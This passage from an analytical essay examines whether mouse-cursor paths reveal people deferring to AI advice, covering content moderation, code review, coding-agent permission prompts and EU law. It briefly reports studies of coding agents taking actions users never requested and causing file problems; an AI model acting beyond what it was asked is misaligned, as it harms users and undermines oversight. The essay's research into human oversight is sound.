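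Looking at the advice more also doesn't mean that the person will resist it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive-care doctors prescribe drugs for a simulated patient before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704), but how often a doctor looked had no clear correlation with how much the advice changed the prescription. With 19 doctors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

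In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants with the help of an AI, and those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly made better choices. Employers therefore have good reason to want to know who is checking. But a straight mouse path doesn't show whether someone checked, and even a record of what they opened or looked at shows it only partly.

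### A thousand acceptances

A hypothetical example shows what an employer could learn from the cursor. Suppose the moderator accepts 1,000 of the classifier's verdicts. She has checked 600 of the posts and agrees with the classifier, hasn't checked another 300, and has doubts about the remaining 100 but defers. Her path bends noticeably on 10% of the posts in each of the first two groups, because hands are imprecise. It bends on only 40% of the posts she has doubts about, because she settles many of her doubts before she moves.

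| What happened | Acceptances | Bent paths | Straight paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and agreed | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Didn't check | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Doubted and deferred | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | 870 |

If the employer flags the 130 bent paths, 40 of them (31%) will be cases where she deferred despite her doubts. Only 10% of a random sample would be such cases, so flagging roughly triples the chance of finding one. It misses 60 of the 100 such cases, but it's a decent way to choose posts for a second opinion.

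A straight path does little to identify an unchecked acceptance. Unchecked acceptances make up 270 of the 870 straight paths, or 31%, compared with 30% of all acceptances.

A share of 30% is not an outlandish assumption. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appears to analyse the same fact-checking experiment as Warren and colleagues. People agreed with the AI on 50% of the claims for which they reported using the evidence and on 64% of the others. Since they reported using the evidence for 67.8% of claims, the share of acceptances made without it was

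(0.322 × 0.64) / (0.678 × 0.50 + 0.322 × 0.64) ≈ 0.38

More precise recording wouldn't help much with unchecked acceptances. If their paths never bent at all, they would make up 300 of 900 straight paths, which is still only 33%. A straight path can be strong evidence of not checking only if people who do check usually produce bent ones. For unchecked acceptances to make up half of the straight paths, 60% of the moderator's well-founded agreements would have to bend, even if the unchecked ones never did:

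300 / (300 + 0.4 × 600 + 60) = 300 / 600 = 50%

Kieslich and colleagues did get that many curved paths by making people start moving within 0.6 seconds, but this was partly because people moved before they had finished reading.

The outlook is worse for an employer who wants to find accepted errors. If we apply the same rates of bending to the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment, the expected number of bent paths is

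6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4

or 13% of the 11. Among the moderator's acceptances as a whole, 13% of paths were also bent. With that mix of causes, flagging bent paths would find accepted errors no more often than picking acceptances at random. The result would improve if people who accept wrong advice have usually noticed something odd about it, which is possible in content moderation but would need evidence.

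### Confidence, difficulty and surprise

Doubt about the verdict and an unsteady hand are the only causes of curved paths considered so far, but in practice there are others.

The moderator may have little confidence in her own judgement, for example because a post is in a dialect she only half understands. Her path to "remove" may then bend whether the classifier recommends removal, recommends publication or is absent. Confidence could also make careful checking harder to detect. In the fact-checking thesis, people were slightly more confident when they had used the evidence (5.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.62). If confidence straightens paths, a moderator who checks carefully will produce straighter ones, and so look more like one who doesn't check. Speed is ambiguous in the same way, since Dechant and colleagues linked it to both trust and confidence.

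Difficulty is probably a bigger problem. Researchers often use curvature to measure how hard a decision is, as Ouellette Zuk (2021) does in *Going Through the Motions*. Classifiers also tend to make more mistakes on hard posts. Paths could therefore curve more when the classifier is wrong, even if the moderator never doubts its verdict.

For example, suppose she accepts the verdicts on 500 easy posts and 500 hard ones. The classifier is wrong on 2% of the easy posts and 20% of the hard ones. Her path bends on 10% of the easy posts and 20% of the hard ones, regardless of whether the verdict is right.

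| | Accepted verdicts | Bent paths | Share bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 10 easy + 100 hard | 1 + 20 = 21 | 19% |
| Right verdicts | 490 easy + 400 hard | 49 + 80 = 129 | 14% |

Her paths depend entirely on how hard the posts are, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that she had sensed some of the classifier's errors.

Difficulty can also make paths straighter, if people stop checking when it becomes laborious. In the first life-support experiment, students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex. If a long post makes the moderator give up checking and accept the verdict, her path may be straighter than for a short one.

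The AI's advice may also surprise the person using it. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) showed that people move the cursor towards what they expect to see. In one task, 57 people chose between two pictures at the top of the screen. Their choice made one of two other pictures more likely to appear at the bottom, but that picture stayed hidden until the cursor crossed an invisible line on the way down. People in a hurry therefore had a reason to head for the likelier side. Of the 57 people, 56 moved towards that side on average, and people moved further towards it when the odds were more uneven.

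Most of these people had learned how the task worked but didn't use this knowledge when choosing between the top pictures. This supports the idea of detecting deference, because it shows that cursor movements can reveal knowledge a person doesn't act on. It also means that an expectation can bend a path without any conflict over the answer. If the classifier recommends "remove" for nine posts in ten, the moderator may start moving the cursor towards "remove" before she has read the verdict. If the verdict is then "publish", she will have to turn back, even if she agrees with it completely.

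The timing of a bend in the cursor's path can help show whether it is a reaction to the AI's verdict, since a movement that began before the verdict appeared can't be. But if the verdict and the post appear together, a participant could first head towards the answer she expects and then correct herself, which would look much like doubt.

### What straighter paths under algorithmic advice could mean

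Wohlschlegel and colleagues found that people's paths were straighter and their responses faster when they relied on an algorithm's advice than when they relied on a human's. This result has at least three explanations.

The straight path alone is compatible with three explanations. People may have had less doubt about the algorithm's estimates. They may have put less effort into comparing the adviser's estimate with their own, in which case the straight path would be a warning sign. Or they may have gone through the same doubts as the people with a human adviser but finished deciding before they moved the cursor.

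Initiation time, the wait before the mouse moves, would help to identify earlier decisions. If people with an algorithm spent a larger share of their response time waiting to move, they probably just decided earlier. If both the wait and the movement were shorter, it would be more plausible that they had less doubt or did less checking.

Separating those two requires looking at how people respond to bad advice. In the task Wohlschlegel and Jussupow planned, the adviser's estimate was sometimes far from the truth. People who had good grounds for their lack of doubt should have accepted the bad estimates much less often than the good ones, while people who weren't comparing the estimates should have accepted both about equally often. But the participants couldn't count the black squares, so even a careful person would have accepted some bad estimates. Estimating how many would require an unaided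 group.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment designed for this purpose would need a baseline in which some moderators judge the same posts without the classifier. Their cursor paths would show how much each post makes people hesitate without advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* shows why this baseline matters. In one of its experiments, people classified images made of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice only on images that were 60% dark. Two groups with the AI misclassified 32% and 35% of these images, while people without it misclassified 4%. Without that comparison, readers might have blamed the errors on the difficulty of the images, since 60% is close to an even split.

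But because the AI was wrong on all images of this kind, the experiment can't show how people respond to right and wrong advice on the same image. In the moderator study, the researchers should show each post, easy or hard, with the right verdict to half of the moderators and with the wrong verdict to the other half. Hard posts then won't have more wrong verdicts than easy ones. The researchers can measure difficulty by the unaided group's error rate. If they also make "publish" and "remove" equally common as verdicts, moderators will have less reason to expect one over the other.

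The wrong verdicts are seeded errors, meaning mistakes planted on purpose. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study that used them with professionals. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations alone and then with an AI, at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but believable.

The researchers also need a record of what each moderator read. They could hide the post until she clicks on it, as the life-support simulation did with its readings. For a long post, recording her scrolling might be enough. Leppanen's *Scroll Tracking and Choice Dynamics* describes a way to track a person's scrolling over time on an ordinary web page, without an eye-tracker. Neither record shows whether she took anything in, so on some posts the researchers should ask her, immediately after she answers,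 what the decisive passage said.

Suppose now that the classifier calls the harmless joke a threat and she accepts this.

| Why she accepted the wrong verdict | Opened the decisive passage | Can report it afterwards | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't check | No | No | Straight |
| Looked but missed the error | Yes | No | Straight |
| Saw the problem and deferred | Yes | Yes | Bent towards "publish" |

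The record and the question together distinguish all three cases without cursor data, so the cursor measure can be tested against them. If paths bend more when moderators can report the decisive passage than when they can't, on the same posts and on the way to the same wrong answer, then the bend probably indicates deference. The employer could then track the cursor instead of asking the question, which nobody would want to answer hundreds of times a day. If paths bend equally in both cases, the bend probably reflects the difficulty of the post or something about the movement.

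Moderators who decide before moving would still produce straight paths. Calluso and colleagues warned people to start sooner if they took more than 1.5 seconds to begin moving. Even that limit would be too short for most posts, so it may be better to let people start when they like and analyse initiation time separately.

Statistical models of the decision could help as well. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) used one to estimate how far people in an air traffic control task treated an aid as an adviser and how far they let it trigger their response more directly. The experiment included a condition without the aid. If estimates like these agreed with the record of what moderators had read, they would provide another check on the cursor data.

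The experiments described here have used most parts of this design, but none appears to have combined them with cursor paths. One obstacle is that knowing deference may be rare. Only one of the 88 students in the second life-support experiment showed it. At that rate, a study would need 4,400 people to collect 50 cases if each person saw one seeded error, or 440 people if each saw ten.

Seeding ten errors per person would work only if people don't become more suspicious. Among students who hadn't seen the aid fail before, 9 of 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 among those who had. However, those students could tell when the aid had failed because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. A moderator who removes a harmless joke usually hears nothing more about it, so she might keep accepting seeded errors long enough to give the researchers the cases they need.

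## Using cursor recording in real review work

So far, the moderator has used the mouse only to choose between two well-separated answers. People who review AI output for a living seldom work like this. They read for seconds or minutes, scroll, open links and select text. Then they press a key or click "accept" or "reject", which are often side by side.

The distance between the buttons matters more than one might expect. Suppose the cursor starts 600 pixels below them. If one button is 400 pixels to the left and the other 400 pixels to the right, the angle between the two direct routes is

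2 × arctan(400 / 600) ≈ 67°

If the buttons are neighbours, with their centres 100 pixels apart, the angle is

2 × arctan(50 / 600) ≈ 10°

People's initial aim with a mouse is imprecise. In *Input device matters for measures of behaviour in online experiments*, Warburton, Campagnoli and colleagues (2025) analysed the movements of people clicking on one target after another as fast as they could. A tenth of a second into a mouse movement, its direction had a spread of 9.7°. If the "accept" and "reject" buttons are next to each other, it is therefore hard to tell a cursor that starts towards "reject" from one badly aimed at "accept", at least until it is close to both.

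The starting point is also a problem, because after reading, the cursor is wherever the last scroll or click left it. A researcher can draw a straight line from there to the chosen button, but if the cursor is to the left of both buttons, the direct route to the right-hand one may pass over the left-hand one. The researcher also has to decide which movements are part of the decision, since someone who traces a sentence with the cursor while reading isn't moving towards an answer.

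Keyboard shortcuts leave no cursor path. On a touch screen, the finger lifts off the glass between taps, so the device records where each tap landed but not how the finger got there.

### Content moderation

Content moderation resembles the laboratory task more closely than most common kinds of review do. Many posts are short, the main choice is between two answers, and moderators make it hundreds of times a day. If a moderator uses a mouse and the buttons are far enough apart, the cursor paths will be usable for some of the posts she reviews.

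Cursor recordings from the rest of the queue are harder to use. If a post is a two-minute video, the reviewer will probably decide before reaching for a button. If the tool also lets her restrict the post, send it to a specialist or name the rule it breaks, a bend in the cursor's path no longer clearly indicates which answer she rejected. An employer that cares about speed also has good reason to offer keyboard shortcuts, which leave no cursor path to record.

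Usable paths come mostly from short posts that are quick to review. She may be most tempted to accept the verdict without reading the post when it is long, because long posts take the most effort to check. A low rate of bending on short posts would therefore be weak evidence about long ones.

### Code review

A programmer who reviews AI-written code may read several files for ten minutes before approving the change. At 100 positions a second, the log will contain 60,000 cursor positions, of which about 100 come from the final movement to the button, which she normally makes after she has decided.

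The last click is often the same whichever answer the reviewer chooses. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, a reviewer chooses between commenting, approving and requesting changes, and then submits the review with the same button in all three cases.

Code review therefore doesn't produce a usable cursor path in the psychologists' sense. A reviewer who changes her mind in the fourth minute will go back to an earlier file or write a comment, and neither appears as a bend between two answers. A reviewer who approves because the automated tests passed, without reading the code, will move the cursor to the button in the same way as one who read every line. Records of which files a reviewer opened are a more promising source, though they don't measure the shape of a movement.

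### Approving an AI agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and takes actions such as running commands and deleting files. Many agents ask for permission before risky actions. These requests should suit mouse-tracking better than code review does, because they are short, the answer is roughly yes or no, and a developer may see dozens a day. The figures from 2026 also suggest that people badly need some check on how they answer.

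*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% could be sensible, because most of the commands are harmless. To find out, the company had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

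The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change that replaces most of the requests with an automated check. But even if people were several times more careful with their own code, they would still miss a lot. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught 6.

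People outside software development aren't obviously more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They let through 148 of the unrequested actions, about 60%, and approved 133 of those by hand. The group that decided on each action separately blocked 20 percentage points more, but still let through about 40%. Some participants may have liked the extra actions, so an approval wasn't necessarily over-reliance.

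People who review code carefully don't always review an agent's permission requests carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These self-reports may, if anything, understate the habit. Even a perfect measure of how someone reviews code would therefore be a poor guide to how they answer permission requests.

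Permission requests seldom produce a usable cursor path. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window where people answer with the keyboard. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also runs as an extension of the code editor VS Code, where a developer could use a mouse. But if each request appears in the same place, she can leave the cursor on the button and click again without moving it. The recording then shows no movement, whether she approved by reflex or read each command carefully with her hand at rest.

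The choice often has more than two answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that Copilot CLI and Codex, two other coding agents, let users approve an action once or give broader permission for the session or longer. A developer whose cursor wavers between "yes" and "yes, and stop asking" may have no doubts about the command and just be tired of the requests. The same paper suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, none of which should turn her cursor towards "no".

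People also can't hesitate over a danger they can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command without making its effects clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Even a conscientious developer who approves it will probably move the cursor straight to the button.

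In 80 of the 290 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips these requests. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. The remaining requests are mostly about actions the check has blocked. At Gusto, a payroll company, the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions.

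These leftover requests might suit cursor recording better than the old ones, because people have more reason to hesitate over them. But a developer who sees a few a week would need months to produce enough cursor paths for a reliable average.

### Mice, trackpads and ordinary websites

Some moderators use a mouse, others use a laptop's trackpad, and some switch between them. In the second data set that Warburton and colleagues analysed, about 80 people used their own equipment at home to click on one target at a time, so they had nothing to decide.

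| Measure in Warburton and colleagues | Mouse | Trackpad |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the movement began | 118 ms | 228 ms |
| Time from the first movement to the click | 485 ms | 571 ms |
| Part of that time spent on the target before clicking | 199 ms | 278 ms |
| Spread of directions early in the movement | 9.7° | 6.7° |
| Index of deviation from a straight line | 0.079 | 0.053 |

Trackpad users started later and took straighter paths than mouse users. If the two groups were of equal size, the published test result implies that their average path deviations differed by about 1.4 standard deviations. If the scores also follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of one mouse user and one trackpad user, the mouse user would have the more crooked average path about 83% of the time.

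If the moderator uses a mouse in the office from Monday to Thursday and a trackpad at home on Friday, the change of device will tend to make her Friday cursor paths start later and bend less. An employer might wrongly conclude that she decides earlier on Fridays or has stopped weighing the alternatives.

The device can also create false differences between groups. In an experiment where people moved the cursor quickly through a target, men seemed to start moving 53 ms sooner than women, but more of the men had used a mouse. When Warburton and colleagues accounted for the device, the difference shrank to 6 ms and was no longer reliable. An employer could avoid most of this by giving everyone the same mouse with the same settings, but that wouldn't help a moderator with a tremor or a sore wrist, whose cursor paths might differ for private health reasons.

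Some evidence suggests that cursor paths are informative even on screens without a start button and answer options in two corners. Ericson, Albert and Bernard (2021), in *Investigating the relationship between web object characteristics and cognitive conflict using mouse-tracking*, had 101 people look for items such as the shopping cart on images of popular websites. Sometimes the item was in an unusual place, such as the top left instead of the top right. For three items (the menu, the cart and the account link), people's paths showed more conflict when the item was in the unusual place, even though their response times and error rates didn't change.

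But these people knew what they wanted to click and only had to find it. The result still suggests that an update that moves the "remove" button could make the moderator's cursor paths more curved until she gets used to the change.

Workload can also affect movement outside the two-button task. In *Mouse Movement Trajectories as an Indicator of Cognitive Workload*, Thorpe, Friedman and colleagues (2021) asked 65 people to move the cursor over one or two targets. People who had to visit both targets started moving later with two targets than with one, and their movements contained more submovements, the smaller movements that make up a longer one. They also reacted more slowly in a side task, a standard test of mental workload. People who could finish after reaching either target showed no such differences.

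Some of the extra submovements may come from having to move the cursor to two places. Still, it's plausible that a busy moderator moves differently from a relaxed one. If so, her cursor paths could change towards the end of a shift even if she treated the classifier's verdicts the same way she had in the morning. The two experiments show that cursor movement on ordinary screens contains information about layout and effort, but neither involved advice or a rejected answer, so it is still unknown whether movement also contains information about reliance.

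### What a better screen would cost

An employer could give moderators the laboratory layout and turn off the keyboard shortcuts. This would produce better paths, but it would take time. The people in the clicking data needed about 0.61 seconds to reach and click each target with a mouse, or 0.81 seconds with a trackpad. If a moderator who used to press one key has to click the start button and then an answer, the movements for 1,000 posts take

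1,000 × 2 × 0.61 s = 1,220 s ≈ 20 minutes

or 27 minutes with a trackpad. The saved keypresses would give back a little of that. On the other hand, the figures come from people who had practised and were going as fast as they could, which nobody does all day. A rule that makes moderators start moving early would also cost accuracy, as Kieslich and colleagues found even with animal names.

In experiments, researchers swap the sides of the answers to cancel out the effects of arm mechanics. This is a bad design for real review work, because a moderator who has learned that "remove" is on the right will click the wrong button if it moves between posts. The employer could instead give half of the moderators one arrangement and half the other, although this would make individuals harder to compare.

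More worryingly, the layout might change the decisions. In an experiment at the University of California, Merced, 80 students heard 72 questions and statements through headphones, half of them about moral issues such as whether murder is sometimes justifiable. They answered by moving the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two boxes in the top corners. On each trial, the software picked one of the boxes at random and slowed any sideways movement away from it to 45% of the normal speed. Students chose that box 51.4% of the time. Several thought the mouse was slow in general, but none reported noticing that it was slower in one direction.

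The researchers explained this with a simulation in which the cursor's speed depends on how strongly the person currently prefers an answer. If x is the strength of that preference and d is a constant, the cursor moves in each time step by

d × x, towards the favoured answer

0.45 × d × x, towards the other answer

The trial ends only when the cursor reaches an answer, and the person's preference keeps fluctuating until then. At the same strength of preference, moving to the other answer takes about 2.2 times as long (1 / 0.45), which leaves more time for a fluctuation to reverse the cursor's direction. This can happen without the person noticing the extra effort or wanting to avoid it.

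An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small, and with 80 students it was only just statistically reliable. If a layout made "remove" easier to the same degree, a moderator who would otherwise split 1,000 posts evenly would remove 14 more. In a fixed layout she might learn to compensate, which the students couldn't do because the slow direction kept changing. On existing screens, the button for accepting the AI's answer may be bigger or nearer than the other one, which could also influence decisions. The laboratory layout could be an improvement in that respect, since both answers are equally far away.

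The timing of a computer's request for an answer may also affect which one people choose. In one set of experiments, an eye-tracker followed participants' gaze while they chose between two answers to a moral question. The computer asked for a decision once they had looked at a randomly selected answer for at least 750 ms and at the other for at least 250 ms. They chose the selected answer 58% of the time, or 54% counting trials that never met these conditions. In a repeat with more evenly balanced questions, participants chose it 52% of the time. A time limit on the moderator's movement isn't tied to her gaze, so it needn't favour either answer, but it could still cut her off before she has finished changing her mind.

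### Is it unobtrusive?

A few lines of code on the page can record the cursor, with no camera and nothing attached to the body. Mouse-tracking is unobtrusive in that sense, as its supporters often say, but it may still change how the moderator behaves.

In *Inside Out*, Levy-Schulman, Ariel and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options while their cursor drew a visible line on the screen. Seeing this line reduced the maximum deviation that the researchers were measuring, in one study with familiar options and in another with new ones. The researchers think this reflects reduced conflict, and that watching themselves lean towards an option helped people settle on it. Another possibility is that people like to draw a neat line.

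For a moderator, just knowing that her employer records the cursor is a much weaker reminder than seeing a line on the screen, so the effect on her may be smaller or absent. But she has a stronger reason to care about the score, because it could affect her job.

Suppose that her employer sends acceptances with bent paths to a second moderator, and that she finds the extra scrutiny unpleasant. All she has to do is keep her hand still until she has decided. In the earlier example of 1,000 acceptances, she deferred despite her doubts on 100 posts, and her path bent on 40 of them. If she learns to wait, so that those paths bend only as often as the others, the employer will flag

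60 + 30 + 10 = 100 posts

of which 10 are cases of deference. That is 10%, the same as in a random sample, so the flag has become useless. Nor can the employer easily tell that she is gaming it, because plenty of people wait before moving anyway.

If the employer instead treats straight paths as a sign of laziness, moderators can add a small detour towards the other button, which takes a fraction of a second and no thought about the post. They can fake initiation time just as easily by waiting three seconds without reading.

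One response is to record people secretly. This would avoid the problem until people found out, which they probably soon would once managers started asking about their cursor paths. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the aim of helping people exercise their own judgement. Anthropic's test used a milder arrangement, in which the testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. That works for a single session with paid volunteers, but an employer could hardly hide what it is measuring from people it evaluates permanently.

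Cursor recordings may also reveal who was moving the cursor, since the account check by Zhang, Yi and colleagues relies on this. Removing the names from a set of recordings may therefore not make them anonymous, particularly if the employer can compare them with other recordings from the same people.

### What European law requires and forbids

The European Union's AI Act is one reason employers might want a measure of over-reliance. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret the output correctly, to override it, and to stay alert to the risk of following it automatically or too readily. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

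Article 14 is about enabling awareness of over-reliance. It doesn't require anyone to measure it, let alone record cursors, and a provider might try to satisfy this part of the article with good instructions and training. The article also covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and some uses in policing, but not ordinary content moderation or coding agents. Article 14 would therefore normally apply to an AI that ranks job applicants, but probably not to the moderator's classifier.

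Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards. Under the amended *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The sections containing Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

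Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. It might cover a system that infers doubt or trust from a moderator's cursor.

The ban concerns inferences from biometric data. Under the Act, this means data produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, even if the data don't identify anyone. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines on the ban treat typing style and body movements as biometric data. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers inferring emotions from keystrokes. If typing style is biometric data, mouse movements probably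 are too.

It is less clear that doubt counts as an emotion. The Act's recitals give happiness, anger, surprise, embarrassment and satisfaction as examples of emotions, but not doubt or trust, and they exclude physical states such as fatigue. An employer could argue that response conflict is part of thinking and not an emotion. But surprise is one of the examples, and a cursor can change direction because a verdict surprised the moderator.

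The argument also weakens as the employer concludes more from the score. Freshfields reports that the guidelines extend the ban to inferring intentions, although Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention them. A system that reports "this path bent by 200 pixels" infers neither an emotion nor an intention, but one that reports "she meant to publish this post and gave in to the classifier" arguably infers an intention. That second conclusion is the one that would make the measure useful.

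The type of software also matters, because the ban covers only AI systems. A fixed formula such as maximum deviation probably isn't one, but a classifier trained on cursor paths, like the one Maldonado and colleagues built, might be. None of this is settled, and the Bundesnetzagentur points out that the guidelines are not binding and that the ban requires a case-by-case assessment. An employer that used a trained system to label workers as doubtful or trusting would be taking a real legal risk. Researchers have more freedom, because the Act doesn't prohibit every emotion recognition system, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains.

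Even if the ban doesn't apply, the Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance as high-risk. From December 2027, Article 14 would therefore also cover a manager who uses an AI system to score moderators' cursor movements, and the system's provider would have to help her stay aware of her tendency to over-rely on the scores. The employer would also have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

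Data-protection law applies whether cursor data is analyzed with a simple formula or a trained classifier. A cursor path linked to a moderator is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so her employer needs a legal basis for recording it. Consent is a weak basis, because an employee who fears the consequences of refusing hasn't consented freely. Employers more often rely on a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against the worker's rights.

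Whatever the legal basis for the recording, Article 13 of the GDPR requires the employer to tell the employee what it collects and why, which nearly rules out routine secret recording. She can also ask for a copy of her data under Article 15. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights, Article 35 requires an impact assessment beforehand. European data-protection authorities give systematic monitoring of employees' workstations as an example of monitoring that needs one. National law can add further requirements. In Germany, a works council, where there is one, has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

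The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely. Scoring cursor paths for conflict doesn't identify anyone, but the employer could later use the raw recordings to do so. Under Article 5, the employer may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The safest design would probably calculate the score on the moderator's own computer and immediately delete the cursor positions. But then nobody could recalculate her scores after discovering that she had switched to a trackpad or that a software update had moved the buttons.

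## Whether cursor paths add to simpler measures

An employer that solved these practical and legal problems would still need a reason to record cursor paths, because its ordinary logs already show how long the moderator took over each post, how often she accepts the classifier's verdicts and, in many cases, how confident the classifier was. If these measures can pick out the classifier errors she accepts, the employer doesn't need the path, even if it reflects her doubts.

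Incremental validity is what a measure adds to the ones already in use. A path score can predict accepted errors without adding anything to simpler measures. In the earlier example of easy and hard posts, the moderator's paths bent more often when she accepted a wrong verdict, but only because the classifier made more of its mistakes on hard posts. Someone who already knew how hard each post was would learn nothing more from the bend.

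### How to test a path score

The click already shows that the moderator accepted a verdict. What the employer doesn't know is whether the verdict was wrong. A test should therefore use only accepted verdicts, include some that researchers know to be wrong, and compare two models that try to tell which ones those are. The simpler model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × decision time + b₂ × difficulty + b₃ × past acceptance rate

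where p is the probability that an accepted verdict is wrong. The other model has one more term, b₄ × path score. Researchers can measure difficulty by the error rate of people who judge the same posts without the classifier. The acceptance rate should come from earlier posts, so that it doesn't include the decisions the model has to predict.

The model with the extra term will always fit its training data at least as well as the model without it, because setting b₄ to zero makes the two identical. A fair comparison needs to test both models on data from new people. If the same moderators appear in the training and test data, a model can learn to identify a careless moderator by her mouse movements and predict errors whenever that style recurs. This would raise its score without helping it predict the errors of moderators who weren't in the training data. One solution is to rotate the test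 set as Maldonado and colleagues did, but hold back a tenth of the moderators each time instead of a tenth of the trials.

Measures other than the path can also carry this kind of information. In *Decomposing the Mouse Cursor*, Coors, Jenkins and colleagues (2025) predicted the buying decisions of 98 people about 30 products. Standard cursor measures gave an accuracy of 35%. Adding features that capture links among users, products and behaviour raised it to 69%. Some of that gain may come from knowing what a particular person tends to buy, and an employer couldn't have equivalent knowledge of a moderator in her first week.

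### A survey that made this comparison

Nobody appears to have tested whether cursor paths add to simpler measures when people review AI output. The nearest equivalent is *Predicting respondent difficulty in web surveys* (Fernández-Fontelo, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed a German web survey. Each respondent got either an easy or a hard version of three questions about work and education. The hard version of one question had wordier answer options, and the hard versions of the other two listed the options in random order. The researchers tried to predict which version each person had seen. Some models used only response time, age and gender, while others also used eight cursor measures, including initiation time, reversals and pauses.

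| Question in Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues | People | Best model with time only | Best model with time and cursor | Same, without correcting for personal habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of employer | 551 | 64.8% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Position at work | 501 | 55.7% | 59.1% | 55.5% |
| Schooling | 548 | 56.4% | 58.9% | 56.2% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The cursor measures raised accuracy by between 1.1 and 3.4 percentage points, or about 6, 17 and 14 more people classified correctly. Even these small gains may be slightly overstated, because the table shows the best of several kinds of model and the researchers also tried four definitions of a pause. Models that used only time had no pauses to define, so they had fewer chances of a lucky result.

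The last column matters most for an employer. To correct for personal habits, the researchers recorded how each person moved the mouse on eight other questions, which had only one version, and analysed how far the person departed from that baseline. For the two questions with reordered options, they also corrected for the position of the chosen answer. Without these corrections, the models with cursor measures did slightly worse than the best time-only models on all three questions. A path score for the moderator would therefore need a record of how she usually moves the mouse, and a new record whenever she changed her mouse.

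The most useful measure also differed between questions. It was response time for the type of employer, initiation time for the position at work and maximum acceleration for schooling, even though the last two questions were hard for the same reason. So a model fitted to one kind of post may well fail on another.

The survey resembles real review work more than most mouse-tracking experiments do because people read ordinary web pages with lists of options, at home, with no start button. But they received no advice, and the models predicted how difficult the question was. In the moderator's case, the simpler model already includes difficulty, so a path score that only detects difficulty would add nothing to it.

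### Conflict that timing can miss

A stronger argument for paths is that they sometimes reveal a conflict that response times don't. In *Mouse Tracking Measures Reveal Cognitive Conflicts Better than Response Time and Accuracy Measures* (Yamauchi, Leontyev and Razavi, 2019), 261 students judged whether the middle arrow in a row of five pointed left or right. The other four arrows could point the opposite way, which is the flanker conflict described earlier. The row could also appear on the side of the screen opposite to the middle arrow's direction, which psychologists call a Simon conflict. To answer, 135 students pressed a key and 126 moved the cursor to a button in one of the top corners.

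The table gives each conflict's F statistic, which grows with the size of the effect relative to the noise. With this many students, a value above about 4 is statistically reliable.

| Measure in Yamauchi and colleagues | Flanker conflict | Simon conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Key-press time | 662 | 8, in the wrong direction |
| Maximum deviation | 519 | 886 |
| Path area | 372 | 899 |

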